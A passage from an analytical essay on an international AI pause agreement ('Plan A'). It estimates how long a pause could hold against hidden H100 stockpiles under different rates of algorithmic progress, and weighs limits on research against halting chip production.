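Assuming 10,000 hidden H100s, the formula gives a hardwired pause of ten years only if methods improve by no more than about 1.4-fold a year. The limit is about 1.8-fold with 1,000 hidden chips and about 1.15-fold with 100,000. The plan is aimed more at runs well beyond Astra, which makes a ten-year pause easier to achieve. If a dangerous model needed a hundred times Astra's 10^27 FLOP, the pause could last ten years with 10,000 hidden chips even if methods improved nearly twofold a year. Ten years is possible, but only if methods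 improve more slowly than nearly all the historical estimates.

The AI Futures Project's reasoning is the hardest to reconcile with the formula. Its researchers estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it prepared for a year before the deal. *Additional research for Plan A* puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them. With that many chips, the formula gives no window.

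Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the project's estimate that a secret effort with 1.5% of the compute would take "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. For the formula to give ten years with 1.5 million chips and 1.5-fold progress, R would have to be about 10^30 FLOP, some 200 times the illustration's assumption. Part of the difference is that a decisive advantage over a rival takes an intelligence explosion, and so a long programme of research, while the illustration stops at the first dangerous training run. The longer figure should not reassure a government worried about a single model that could help someone make a pathogen.

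The blog post gives two other reasons for finishing the work of a deal within a decade or two. First, the deal might collapse before anyone could cheat successfully. The New START treaty and its predecessor lasted a few decades, but the Iran deal barely lasted two years. Second, falling hardware needs would make the deal unenforceable within a few decades, once a university laboratory had enough equipment to train a dangerous model. The formula is roughly consistent with this, since sixteen H100s would be enough after 25 years if progress were 1.5-fold a year, or after nine years if it were threefold.

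Plan A tries to keep g low by holding back better methods and letting AI improve mainly through more compute. According to a reply under the follow-up post, this is because methods spread to secret projects and compute doesn't. The drawback is a growing stock of powerful declared chips. *Additional research for Plan A* relays Tom Davidson's criticism that these chips are "dry tinder", which developers could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the deal broke down. The post raises the possibility of limiting compute instead, which it says would be easier to enforce.

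Limiting research works better against hidden chips than stopping the production of training chips, because only limits on research affect them. If a government openly quits the halt, stopping production works better, since there would be fewer chips to seize. A strict halt could in principle do both, but it would have to do so before the hidden stock grew much larger.
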